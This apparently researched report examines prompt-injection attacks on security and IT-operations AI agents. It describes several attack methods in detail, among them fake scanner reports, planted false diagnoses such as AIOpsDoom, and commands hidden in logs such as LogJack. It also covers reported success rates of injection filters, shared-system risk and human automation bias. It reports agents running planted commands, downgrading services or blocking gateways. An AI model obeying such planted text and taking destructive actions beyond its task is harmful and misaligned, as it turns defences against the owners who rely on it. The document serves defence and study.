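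The Sentry figure is probably not new. In June 2026, Tenet demonstrated a forerunner that used fake Sentry reports to hijack coding agents. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests and 2,388 exposed organisations. The number of organisations looks like the same count as the Sentry figure, described differently.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with a much larger claim, that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The claim appears to be based on how many of them use the services, since the article gives figures of 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it also has an agent that can read the logs and change the settings. The six confirmed companies are 1.2% of the Fortune 500, although Tenet could presumably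 see only some of the set-ups.

Tenet reported its findings to the three companies in June. It says they fixed what they could before the talk but acknowledge that they cannot prevent the general pattern of attack on their side. The news reports give the companies' position only in Tenet's words, but it is plausible. A firewall has to record what it blocks, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* explains that Sentry's identifiers are often public so that applications can send error reports.

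Tenet has a commercial interest in this account because it sells protection against rogue agents. It argues that the real fix is software that watches an agent and stops it before it acts. There would be less need for such a product if the platforms could solve the problem themselves. The success rate and exposure counts come from Tenet. The basic mechanism is easier to accept because other researchers have also misled models with text planted in logs.

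The agents in these demonstrations were coding and operations assistants that read security data or error reports, not dedicated triage products. Microsoft's triage agent, with only its required permissions, could not have changed a domain record. IANS recommends read-only permissions for any agent that reads logs or alerts, with no access to DNS, identity systems or production. This restriction would have stopped the Cloudflare attack but not, by itself, the Sentry attack, in which Seer only had to supply an analysis that Cursor trusted. A read-only triage agent could mislead a response agent in the same way.

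## How can the agent be led to take harmful response actions?

Attackers could turn automatic defences against their owners long before language models were connected to them. An intrusion-prevention system (IPS) monitors network traffic and blocks addresses that seem to be attacking. But the sender of a packet fills in its source address, and the basic internet protocol does not verify it. An attacker can therefore send hostile-looking traffic that appears to come from the bank that handles a company's payroll, and an IPS that reacts automatically will block the bank.

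Forging a source address is harder when two computers must exchange replies before a connection opens, because the replies go to the real owner of the address. Forgery works best against rules that react to a single packet, and against traffic that needs no such exchange, such as ordinary DNS queries. Defenders limited the damage by blocking an address only after it had completed a connection, letting blocks expire, and listing addresses that the IPS must never block.

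In 2007, the security researcher Daniel Cid showed that planted text could have the same effect without forged traffic. The tools DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts read login records and blocked addresses with too many failed logins. An attacker could insert someone else's address into the recorded text, and the tools would block that address. Their developers could fix this by tightening the pattern that extracted the address. A language model does not rely on such a pattern, so its developers have no equivalent fix.

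In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues cite two later studies in which altered telemetry misled defence systems that had learned by trial and error. Both studies assumed that the attacker had already broken into the network. If an agent reads log text, the attacker does not need to break in first, because outsiders can write some of that text. The agent may also be able to take many more actions than an intrusion prevention system, so its response could do harm in more ways.

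### Four ways a response can do harm

An agent can act on the wrong target, do more than the threat requires, act too early, or make a "repair" that weakens security. The table gives examples for each kind of target.

| Error | Identity | Endpoint | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Disables the payroll clerk's account when the intruder is using a contractor's | Isolates a healthy laptop | Stops the nightly backup instead of the malicious program |
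| Too broad | Resets every password in the finance department because of one stolen password | Isolates a whole office because of one infected laptop | Shuts down the payroll application because of one infected container |
| Too early | Disables one stolen account while the intruder still holds two others | Wipes a laptop before anyone copies its memory | Deletes the container that holds the only copy of the intruder's tools |
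| Harmful repair | Turns off the second login step to clear a series of login errors | Adds the attacker's program to the antivirus software's list of exceptions | Downgrades a database to a version with a known flaw |

An attacker may only need to change a name or an address to cause the first error, as in the SpiderLabs test. The second error can follow from a correct diagnosis, as in Addington's example of the isolated domain controller. An attacker could provoke this response by making sure defenders detect the attack on a machine the organisation cannot do without.

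An agent that acts too early can destroy evidence. Restarting a computer erases the contents of its memory, and deleting a container usually deletes its files. An intruder who wants to remove traces could set off an alert on purpose so that the agent restarts the computer or deletes the container.

An early response can also warn an intruder. If the intruder has the clerk's password and a second account that nobody has found, disabling the clerk's account shows the intruder that they have been noticed, and they can switch to the other account. Waiting is also risky, since ransomware can encrypt a network while analysts are still looking for every foothold. Isolating an endpoint through EDR software is often a reasonable compromise, because the machine stays on and its memory remains available.

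Agents may be too ready to act. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, summarises results from OpenSec, a test of how incident response agents handle misleading evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took containment actions, such as isolating a machine or resetting an account, in 100% of cases, with a false positive rate of 82.5%. If an agent always contains something, an attacker only has to influence which target it chooses. Promptfoo recommends requiring the agent to retrieve trusted evidence about a target before containing it.

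A harmful repair is probably the hardest of the four errors to notice. People complain when they lose access to an account or a bank, but a downgraded database keeps working, and the ticket lists the problem as solved.

### A blocked network gateway

In a 2026 study, Nguyen tested whether text planted in logs could make a deployed detection and response system act against its owner, an attack Nguyen calls "actuator hijacking". The system's language model reads logs and can change firewall rules without human approval. The attacker has no access to the SOC and can only cause activity on a monitored machine, as any attack does.

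An automated test ran eight attack scenarios in four categories, and three succeeded when the system had no defences. In one, the system blocked the network gateway, the device that connects the local network to other networks. Attackers have long used forged packets to cause the same problem in intrusion prevention systems (IPS), but here the attacker used text in a log.

With the full set of defences, none of the eight scenarios ended in a harmful action. The main defence accepts each detail of a proposed action, such as the address to block, only if it comes from a trusted field of the original record, not from the model's reasoning. The study counted only what got past this check, so the model may still have accepted the attacker's story in some scenarios. The check also depends on the trusted field being accurate. If an attacker could forge traffic from the gateway, the gateway's address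 would appear in that field.

Eight scenarios are too few to show that the defence is reliable. A defence that let through one attack in five would still stop all eight about 17% of the time (0.8^8). Nguyen acknowledges that the results cover one model in one deployment. No journal or preprint record of the study appears to be public, so it is best treated as a demonstration that this can happen, not as a measure of how often it would.

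### False explanations that lead to harmful repairs

An attacker can also lead an agent to make a change that looks like good maintenance. In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Pasquini and colleagues attacked agents used for AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents investigate faults, such as a failing website, and then recommend or carry out a repair.

The attack tool AIOpsDoom needs no inside knowledge of its target. It explores the target's public pages and forms, then sends faulty requests so that the resulting error records contain the attacker's text. In one experiment, 120 requests to a test social network produced 29 such records. The errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an engineer to request an investigation.

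The planted text gives a false but plausible cause for the errors, followed by a repair that would make sense if the cause were real. It contains no instruction for the agent to abandon its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the text offers the agent an easy way to finish that task.

They tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. For every combination they tried three harmful repairs:

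- adding a software source that the attacker controls
- downgrading a service to a version with known flaws
- weakening a security setting, for example by replacing encrypted checks between services with unencrypted ones

The agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials, five for each of the 36 combinations. GPT-4.1 was somewhat harder to mislead than GPT-4o, adopting the repair in 84% of trials compared with 96%. Downgrades worked best, at 93%, perhaps because engineers often fix faults that way. The attack succeeded least often on the hotel service, at 82%, because the attacker could insert text only into recorded web addresses, where the encoding garbled it.

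An agent counted as having "adopted" a repair if another language model judged that the agent's final answer matched the attacker's aim. The 90% therefore includes recommendations, which an engineer could still reject. But the agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one case, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct.

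The attack also worked without an alert. In a smaller test, the more resistant agent design, running GPT-4.1, inspected each application without being told of any problem and adopted the harmful repair in 11 of 15 trials.

The attack depended on the false explanation. Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with ten standard injection phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and kept the same harmful repair. They tested GPT-4o on the social network, the easiest conditions for an attacker, and none of the attacks succeeded. In 54% of the trials, the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures.

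Pasquini and colleagues did not test the attack on SOC agents, but they expect it to work because those agents read the same kinds of telemetry. A SOC agent may be harder to deceive, since its job is to look for attacks. But in Canale's tests of alert triage, SOC agents accepted cover stories that contained no commands.

### Planted commands in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a more direct method, in which the planted text includes the exact command the attacker wants the agent to run. Shah put 32 such texts into realistic logs, error reports and build records on Amazon's cloud platform. Some were crude, while others cited an invented company procedure and looked like ordinary advice on fixing an error. The commands would have widened an account's permissions, copied data out, changed settings, created resources or run the attacker's code. Ten control records contained realistic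 errors but no attack.

Eight models each acted as a debugging assistant that could read the records and issue commands to "investigate and fix issues". The test software recorded the commands without running them. It gave every model each text five times, for 160 attack trials and 50 control trials.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on a control record |
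|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Some of this danger does not come from attackers, since Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless control records than on planted ones. Some of the controls described incidents that someone had already resolved, to test whether a model would repeat old repairs. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns and did not validate the method, so the last two columns are less certain than the first.

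Models often treated text in the log as authoritative. In all five trials with one such text, Devstral gave an account wider permissions, explaining that "the resolution is documented in the logs". In five trials each, GPT-4o never followed one crude text but always followed one that cited a company procedure.

Agents sometimes caused harm even after detecting an attack. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that a command would send data to a suspicious address. It removed the address and ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system. Sonnet 4.6 detected planted text in 72% of its trials but still ran dangerous commands in 19%.

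When Shah told the models to report their findings and not carry out any repairs, Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, while no other model did so in more than 2%. Nothing in this version blocked the models from running commands, so the low rates depended on the models following the instruction.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted LogJack but not GhostJacking

Sonnet 4.6 never ran LogJack's planted commands, but the GhostJacking attack on Cloudflare misled it nine times out of ten. The two results are compatible, partly because they measure different things.

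Shah counted a success only if the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, and the test software stopped each trial at that command. Sonnet ran a dangerous command of its own in 31 trials, so nobody knows what it would have done next. It ran no dangerous commands on the control records, which suggests that the planted text influenced it. The 19% figure is therefore closer to what Tenet measured, which was apparently whether the agent made the harmful change, however it worded the command.

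The planted texts also differed. Shah wrote 32 texts in advance and used the same ones on every model, so LogJack's results average over good and bad attempts. Tenet needed only one text that worked, which was the imitation scanner report. Tenet may have used a model's refusals to refine the wording, but the news reports do not establish this for the Cloudflare text.

In both tests, the agent's task was broad enough to include repairs. Shah's models had a short general instruction to investigate and fix problems. In Tenet's test, an analyst asked Claude Code, a finished product with its own standing instructions, to review a blocked request. A scanner's finding is relevant to that review, so an agent could reasonably treat it as part of the job.

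The tools might explain some of the difference. Shah's models had a general command line, and many of the planted commands were plainly risky, such as downloading code and immediately running it. In the Cloudflare attack, the agent used a connector made for changing settings, and edits to DNS records are routine. But the tools cannot be the whole explanation, because SC Media reports that the Datadog attack, in which Claude Code ran a planted command, also worked with Sonnet 4.6.

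The form of the text is probably the most important factor. When Pasquini and colleagues changed only the text and kept the same model, agent and application, the attack went from usually working to never working. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on Sonnet 4.6. A SOC should not take a 0% score on a fixed set of attacks as evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can choose the wording.

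### Injection filters and AIOpsShield

One possible defence is to scan telemetry for planted instructions before the agent reads it. Both studies tested commercial or openly available filters for this, but the filters caught very little.

| Filter | Test | Planted texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | AIOpsDoom | 0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | AIOpsDoom | 0% |
| DataSentinel | AIOpsDoom | 15% |
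| Microsoft Prompt Shields | LogJack | 1 of 32 |
| Google Model Armor | LogJack | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | LogJack | 1 of 32 |

Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of an agent's searches, so it could not catch Shah's texts. The other filters did detect the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error messages apparently made the planted commands look like normal operations. AIOpsDoom's texts pose a further problem because they contain a diagnosis and a suggested repair, as a genuine support note might.

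Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed AIOpsShield, a defence that removes everything an outsider could have written instead of trying to recognise attacks.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through every public page and form it can find. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to find the fields outsiders can write to. A language model drafts a template for each affected type of record, and software checks that the template works. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

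Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of these fields with neutral labels. For example, a username that contains a false explanation might become "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still access the original record.

When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The defense seemed to have little effect on the agent's ordinary work. On twelve maintenance tasks without an attacker, each attempted three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 attempts with AIOpsShield and 18 without it.

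However, the defence can miss a field the marker never reached or a record with no regular structure. It also does not protect against a malicious tool or other sources an attacker has corrupted. Pasquini and colleagues recommend using it alongside other defences.

AIOpsShield would be harder to use in a SOC than in IT operations. An agent can diagnose the faults in the maintenance tasks, such as a wrong port number or a missing database user, without reading what a visitor typed. In a SOC, that text may be the main evidence of an attack. AIOpsShield might still suit an agent that carries out responses, if a separate agent without those powers examined the original text. But the examining agent's findings could then pass the attacker's explanation to the responding agent, as happened between Seer and Cursor.

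### Have outsiders done this to a working SOC?

No publicly documented case appears to show an outsider turning a deployed SOC agent's response powers against its owner. Nguyen was a researcher testing a deployed system. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported GhostJacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

The closest case outside a laboratory involved coding agents rather than SOC agents. According to Hackread, Tenet reported that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, ran its test code during its earlier work on fake Sentry error reports. The code was harmless, but the case shows that text from outside can make agents act inside real companies.

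In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. The known attempts against defenders' AI, such as GuardBreaker, have targeted its analysis rather than its ability to act.

The lack of known cases may also partly reflect how easily such an attack could be mistaken for a malfunction. An organisation that lost its network connection for an hour could easily blame a faulty automated response and never look for the log entry that triggered it.

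## Why can one failure affect many systems at once?

One failure can affect many systems when the same agent protects several networks or when several organisations run copies of it. A log entry that tricks such an agent into blocking a gateway can do far more damage than it would if only one organisation used the agent. An ordinary fault in a shared system can spread the same way without an attacker.

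### Four sources of scale

One agent often handles every alert of a given type. Suppose ten analysts share 200 login alerts a day, and one of them too readily blames failed logins on old tablets. That analyst could misjudge about 20 alerts a day, and a colleague may notice and correct the habit. A single agent with the same habit could misjudge all 200.

Many customers also use the same model, standing instructions and supplier. An attacker who finds wording that misleads one customer's agent can try it on the others with little extra effort.

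Using a model from a different supplier may reduce the risk of shared failures less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

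*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that any claim of excessive agreement between models depends on the baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than a third of the time when both are wrong. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to a SOC, since neither model catches an alert that both misjudge. A bigger limitation is that Kim and colleagues did not test models on security alerts.

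AI-written programs can also share failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents running 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions had many failures in common, although the agents wrote them separately.

Developers often train one model on another's answers, which may make shared weaknesses more common. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different attacks it took to break every model in a group of eight. After all eight had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the average fell from 5.4 attacks to 4.1. The attacks were designed to get harmful answers from the models, which is a different task from misleading a triage agent.

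An agent that stores a bad lesson or rule can repeat the same error over time. If a bad lesson leads it to wrongly close three alerts a week, it will wrongly close 156 in a year. If the supplier copies that lesson to fifty customers with similar alerts, the total is 7,800 a year.

Finally, an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. If a fault makes an agent suspend one legitimate account every ten seconds, and nobody stops it for half an hour, it will suspend 180 accounts. An analyst who made the same mistake but took ten minutes over each case would suspend three in that time.

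### Fifty organisations and one shared system

Suppose fifty organisations each face a 2% chance that their triage agent will fail badly this year. They might run fifty independent systems, or all rely on one shared system that fails for all of them or none.

| | Fifty independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody has a failure | 36% | 98% |
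| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 2% |
| Chance that all fifty fail | Practically zero | 2% |

The expected number of organisations affected each year is 50 × 0.02 = 1 in both cases. With independent systems, one or two failures in a year would be normal, and the other organisations could keep working and perhaps help. With a shared system, most years pass without any failure, but when the system does fail, all fifty organisations need help at once.

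A good track record is weak evidence that a shared system is safe. A system with a 2% chance of complete failure each year still has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of getting through ten years without one.

No single organisation has much reason to avoid the shared system, because its own risk is 2% whether or not it shares. It may even be better off sharing, since a large supplier can afford more testing than a small one. If that testing cut the risk to 1%, the expected number of failures would halve, but there would still be a 1% chance that all fifty fail together. Sharing also makes deliberate attacks more likely, because an attacker who can reach fifty victims through one system has more reason to target it.

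### Why insurers and regulators care

Suppose one insurer covers all fifty organisations and each failure costs it $1 million. The average cost is $1 million a year whether the organisations use independent systems or share one. With independent systems, $4 million would cover the claims in about 99.7% of years, but with a shared system the insurer needs $50 million for the one year in fifty when all the organisations are hit at once.

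*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. None of the products publicly offered to cover the failure of a shared model across many policyholders. The comparison used insurers' public materials, not their contracts. A single policyholder might still have a valid claim under an ordinary cyber policy.

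Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit many customers at once. But Leung and colleagues point out that a fault in a model, unlike a hurricane, has no obvious outside trigger or measurable strength. This makes it hard to write a contract that spreads the risk among other insurers or investors. Leung and colleagues suggest that customers arrange a second model supplier, which reduces the shared risk only if that supplier can actually take over.

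The size of the largest possible loss is uncertain. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once. A report he co-wrote with AIUC, which sells AI insurance, describes a scenario in which a severe event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that the scenario is not a forecast.

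Regulators who inspect firms one by one can miss the shared risk. An inspector who visited all fifty organisations would find the same modest 2% each time, and would see the danger only by asking which supplier each of them used. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* describes a European Systemic Risk Board study that warns about this kind of concentration among a few AI providers. According to a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), widespread outages with no malicious cause have also become more important and can threaten the wider financial system.

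Governments might also have to pay for losses that insurers cannot. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses, similar to the one for nuclear accidents.

### Two accidents that reached many organisations

Two accidents show how far the effects of a fault in a shared security system can reach. No AI agent was at fault in either, so they don't show how often agents fail.

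The larger one began on July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, when CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update to the patterns that its EDR software, Falcon, uses to detect attacks. One new pattern required Falcon to check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testing missed the fault. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The program that checked new patterns also assumed all 21 values would be there. Four earlier releases of the same type had worked, which gave CrowdStrike more confidence in the new one.

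CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), or more than 100,000 a minute on average. These devices made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations.

Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the update, because computers that had already crashed still needed repair. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that administrators had to fix each computer by hand unless they could automate the repair. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before. That was close to a full recovery, since the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

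Some customers had chosen to run Falcon one or two releases behind the latest version, so that others would encounter any new fault first. This did not help. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the setting applied only to the software, while CrowdStrike released detection patterns separately. The company has since started to release new patterns in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

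The other accident is closer to what a triage agent might do, because it began with false warnings about stolen passwords. Microsoft's Entra service checks logins for business customers. On April 18, 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens, which keep an app logged in without asking for the password again, instead of only information about the tokens. Microsoft cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but this accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. The alerts led Entra to block accounts.

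*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reproduces the Microsoft support statement that gives this explanation. The statement dates the alerts to a five-hour period on Sunday, April 20, but the site's writer lost access on Saturday, and the audit log shows the cancellation at 05:01 UTC that day. The log is probably more reliable than the date in the statement.

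Microsoft said the tokens belonged to a "small percentage of users" and gave no total. Wancore, which republished a report by the news site BleepingComputer, quotes an administrator at a managed service provider who found about a third of the company's own accounts locked. Another security provider received more than 20,000 leaked-password notifications overnight from different customers. Both figures come from Reddit posts, and the second counts notifications, not locked accounts.

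There is no overall figure for recovery time either. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros regained access by resetting the password, which is quick for one person but much slower for a help desk that has to do it for hundreds of locked-out staff. Microsoft's service status page showed no Entra problem for the writer's organisation, so administrators there had to work out for themselves whether an attack was under way.

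### An agent that suspends accounts for many clients

Managed service providers run computer systems for other companies, and some rely on a specialist for security. On July 8, 2026, one such specialist, Blackpoint Cyber (2026), launched an agent that can contain identity attacks for all its clients. The agent covers Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts and is included in every tier of the company's identity protection service.

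The agent looks for signs of a stolen account, such as a suspicious login or inbox rule. If its confidence is high enough, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends open sessions and records its reasoning. It passes less certain cases to Blackpoint's analysts. The company reports that containment takes less than two minutes on average and 21 seconds at the fastest. In the payroll example, that could stop the intruder before they read any invoices.

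Blackpoint has described the agent's limits only in general terms. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the model first worked alongside analysts until its recommendations consistently matched their validated decisions. The announcements do not give the confidence threshold, the share of suspensions that are wrong, or any cap on how many accounts the agent may suspend. They also give different figures for how many accounts its training data came from, "nearly a million" in one and "millions" in the other.

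The error rate matters because the volume is high. Blackpoint reports that in 2025, before this launch, it disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes on average, or about 29,000 in the year. If 1% of that many suspensions were mistakes, about 290 people would be wrongly locked out. Those lockouts would be a nuisance if they were spread over a year and many clients, but if one shared fault caused them all on the same morning, some clients might have to stop work.

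The agent also keeps retraining on analysts' decisions, which should correct many of its errors but could also teach it to repeat mistakes that analysts make repeatedly. Blackpoint does not say whether what the agent learns from one client affects its decisions for the others.

A provider also has to help all its clients recover at the same time. If fifty clients each need two hours of an analyst's time, five analysts would need to work non-stop for 20 hours. The provider that received 20,000 Entra notifications would have needed more than 3,000 hours to spend ten minutes on each. In practice, one explanation from Microsoft could settle most of them, so a provider that quickly recognises a common cause saves a lot of work.

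### Why one manipulation may not work everywhere

Real failures are usually less uniform than in the fifty-organisation example, where a shared system fails for everyone or for no one. The CrowdStrike update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or Windows computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes. The Entra accident blocked only one account in the writer's organisation.

Planted text is even less predictable. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks that beat the most resistant model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

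Customers also give the same agent different data. The Emerging Evaluations Project found that planted text that works among a few log records may fail among many. A cover story about an emergency repair might convince an agent at a company that makes such repairs every week but look odd at one that never does.

The effect of a wrong verdict depends partly on each customer's permissions and local settings. The same verdict might trigger an old playbook that disables an account at one customer, but only add a note to a ticket at another.

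These differences reduce the damage but may not remove the shared risk. Suppose local settings protect forty of the fifty organisations, so a failure of the shared system harms only ten. Those ten still have a 2% chance of failing together each year. If the fifty systems were independent, the chance of ten or more failing in the same year would be about one in 20 million.

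## Do human reviewers catch the agent's wrong decisions?

An attentive analyst could stop a shared fault before it harms fifty customers, or correct an ordinary mistake about one payroll clerk. Whether analysts do depends on when they review the agent's work and what they see.

### Before an action, after it, or never

An analyst has to look at the case if the agent needs approval to disable the clerk's account. Even if the agent disables the account without asking, someone usually reviews the case afterwards, because the clerk can't log in on Monday morning and phones the help desk.

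People review a case the agent has closed only if someone has decided in advance to check closed alerts, and teams often buy the agent to avoid that work. SecurityBrief UK describes guidance to have people review the low-severity alerts that AI closes, on the assumption that it will miss some threats.

Reviewing every closure would be impractical. If an agent closes 5,000 alerts a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, the checks would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. A SOC with that many analysts available would have little need for the agent. Serious cases would take even longer to check, since the analysts in *SherAgent* needed 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. Most SOCs could check only a small share of closures, such as a random sample.

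### Automation bias

People who review a machine's answers tend to accept them without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a summary of the research, distinguishes two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy laptop. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers found both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks with automated systems that did not use AI.

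The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Effort is a particular problem in a SOC, where an analyst can agree with the agent in one click but may have to search several systems to disagree.

How often people follow wrong AI advice varies a lot. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people did an identification task with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the advice was wrong on an easy case, cadets at the US Military Academy had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

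In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples with advice from an AI. They dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and replaced a wrong judgement with the AI's correct one in 29. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

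Some evidence suggests that professionals are better at reviewing AI advice in their own work. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because paid online participants have little reason to check the AI's advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal cases caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice.

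### A trial with deliberately wrong verdicts

The best evidence on security analysts comes from a Microsoft trial of its own phishing agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and gave each a queue of 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 52 worked without the agent, and another of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could read its explanation. Analysts were paid for speed and accuracy, earning four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

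The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono fabricated one in each queue. He gave a malicious email a false "harmless" verdict, attributed it to the agent, and attached an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working unaided.

The wrong verdict may not explain the whole difference, because the order of the emails also differed. Analysts with the agent saw this email after the ones marked malicious, among 19 harmless ones, while the unaided group saw all the emails in random order. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts, which could separate the two effects, but Bono does not report how often that group missed this email. Each analyst also saw only one such email, so the percentages are based on roughly 26 misses out of 56 and 9 out of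 52.

The analysts had good reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that when it judged an alert harmless, it was right about 95% of the time, and in their queue it was right 19 times out of 20. An analyst who always agreed would have made only one mistake in 20, but that mistake would have been dismissing a real threat.

Each queue also contained a harmless email with a malicious verdict attributed to the agent. Analysts with the agent wrongly judged this email malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% for unaided analysts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts with the agent were not automatically accepting malicious verdicts. Even so, a response that required their approval would have gone ahead against a harmless email about half the time. Bono used only five such emails, which may have looked unusually suspicious.

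Microsoft's product closes emails it judges harmless without human review. Bono argues that the trial supports this because analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the planted misses, and unaided analysts caught 83%, while automatic closure would have caught none. The results are at least as strong an argument for hiding the verdict from analysts as for skipping their review.

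This trial also appears to be the source of Microsoft's claim that its agent helps analysts find up to 6.5 times more malicious emails. That increase is in the number found per minute of an analyst's time. About 83% of it came from analysts not having to review the emails that the agent had closed.

### How analysts use language models at work

Analysts who choose when to consult a language model rarely ask it for a verdict. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The largest group, 31%, were about computer commands, usually what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing. Only about 4% were requests for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious.

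The eSentire analysts had already started investigating and used GPT-4 to understand one piece of evidence, whereas an analyst who reviews a triage agent's work receives a finished conclusion. GPT-4 also had no access to eSentire's systems. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether its answers or the analysts' decisions were right. Their study therefore shows what help analysts want, but not how well analysts would catch a wrong verdict.

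One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors. Analysts may also keep trusting an agent if they don't notice its errors.

More recent interviews suggest that SOC staff know about the danger of over-reliance. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Of the five risks they asked about, over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. A SOC manager described how people skip a review once because the tool has been working well, and then skip it "again and again". A few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify the model's output.

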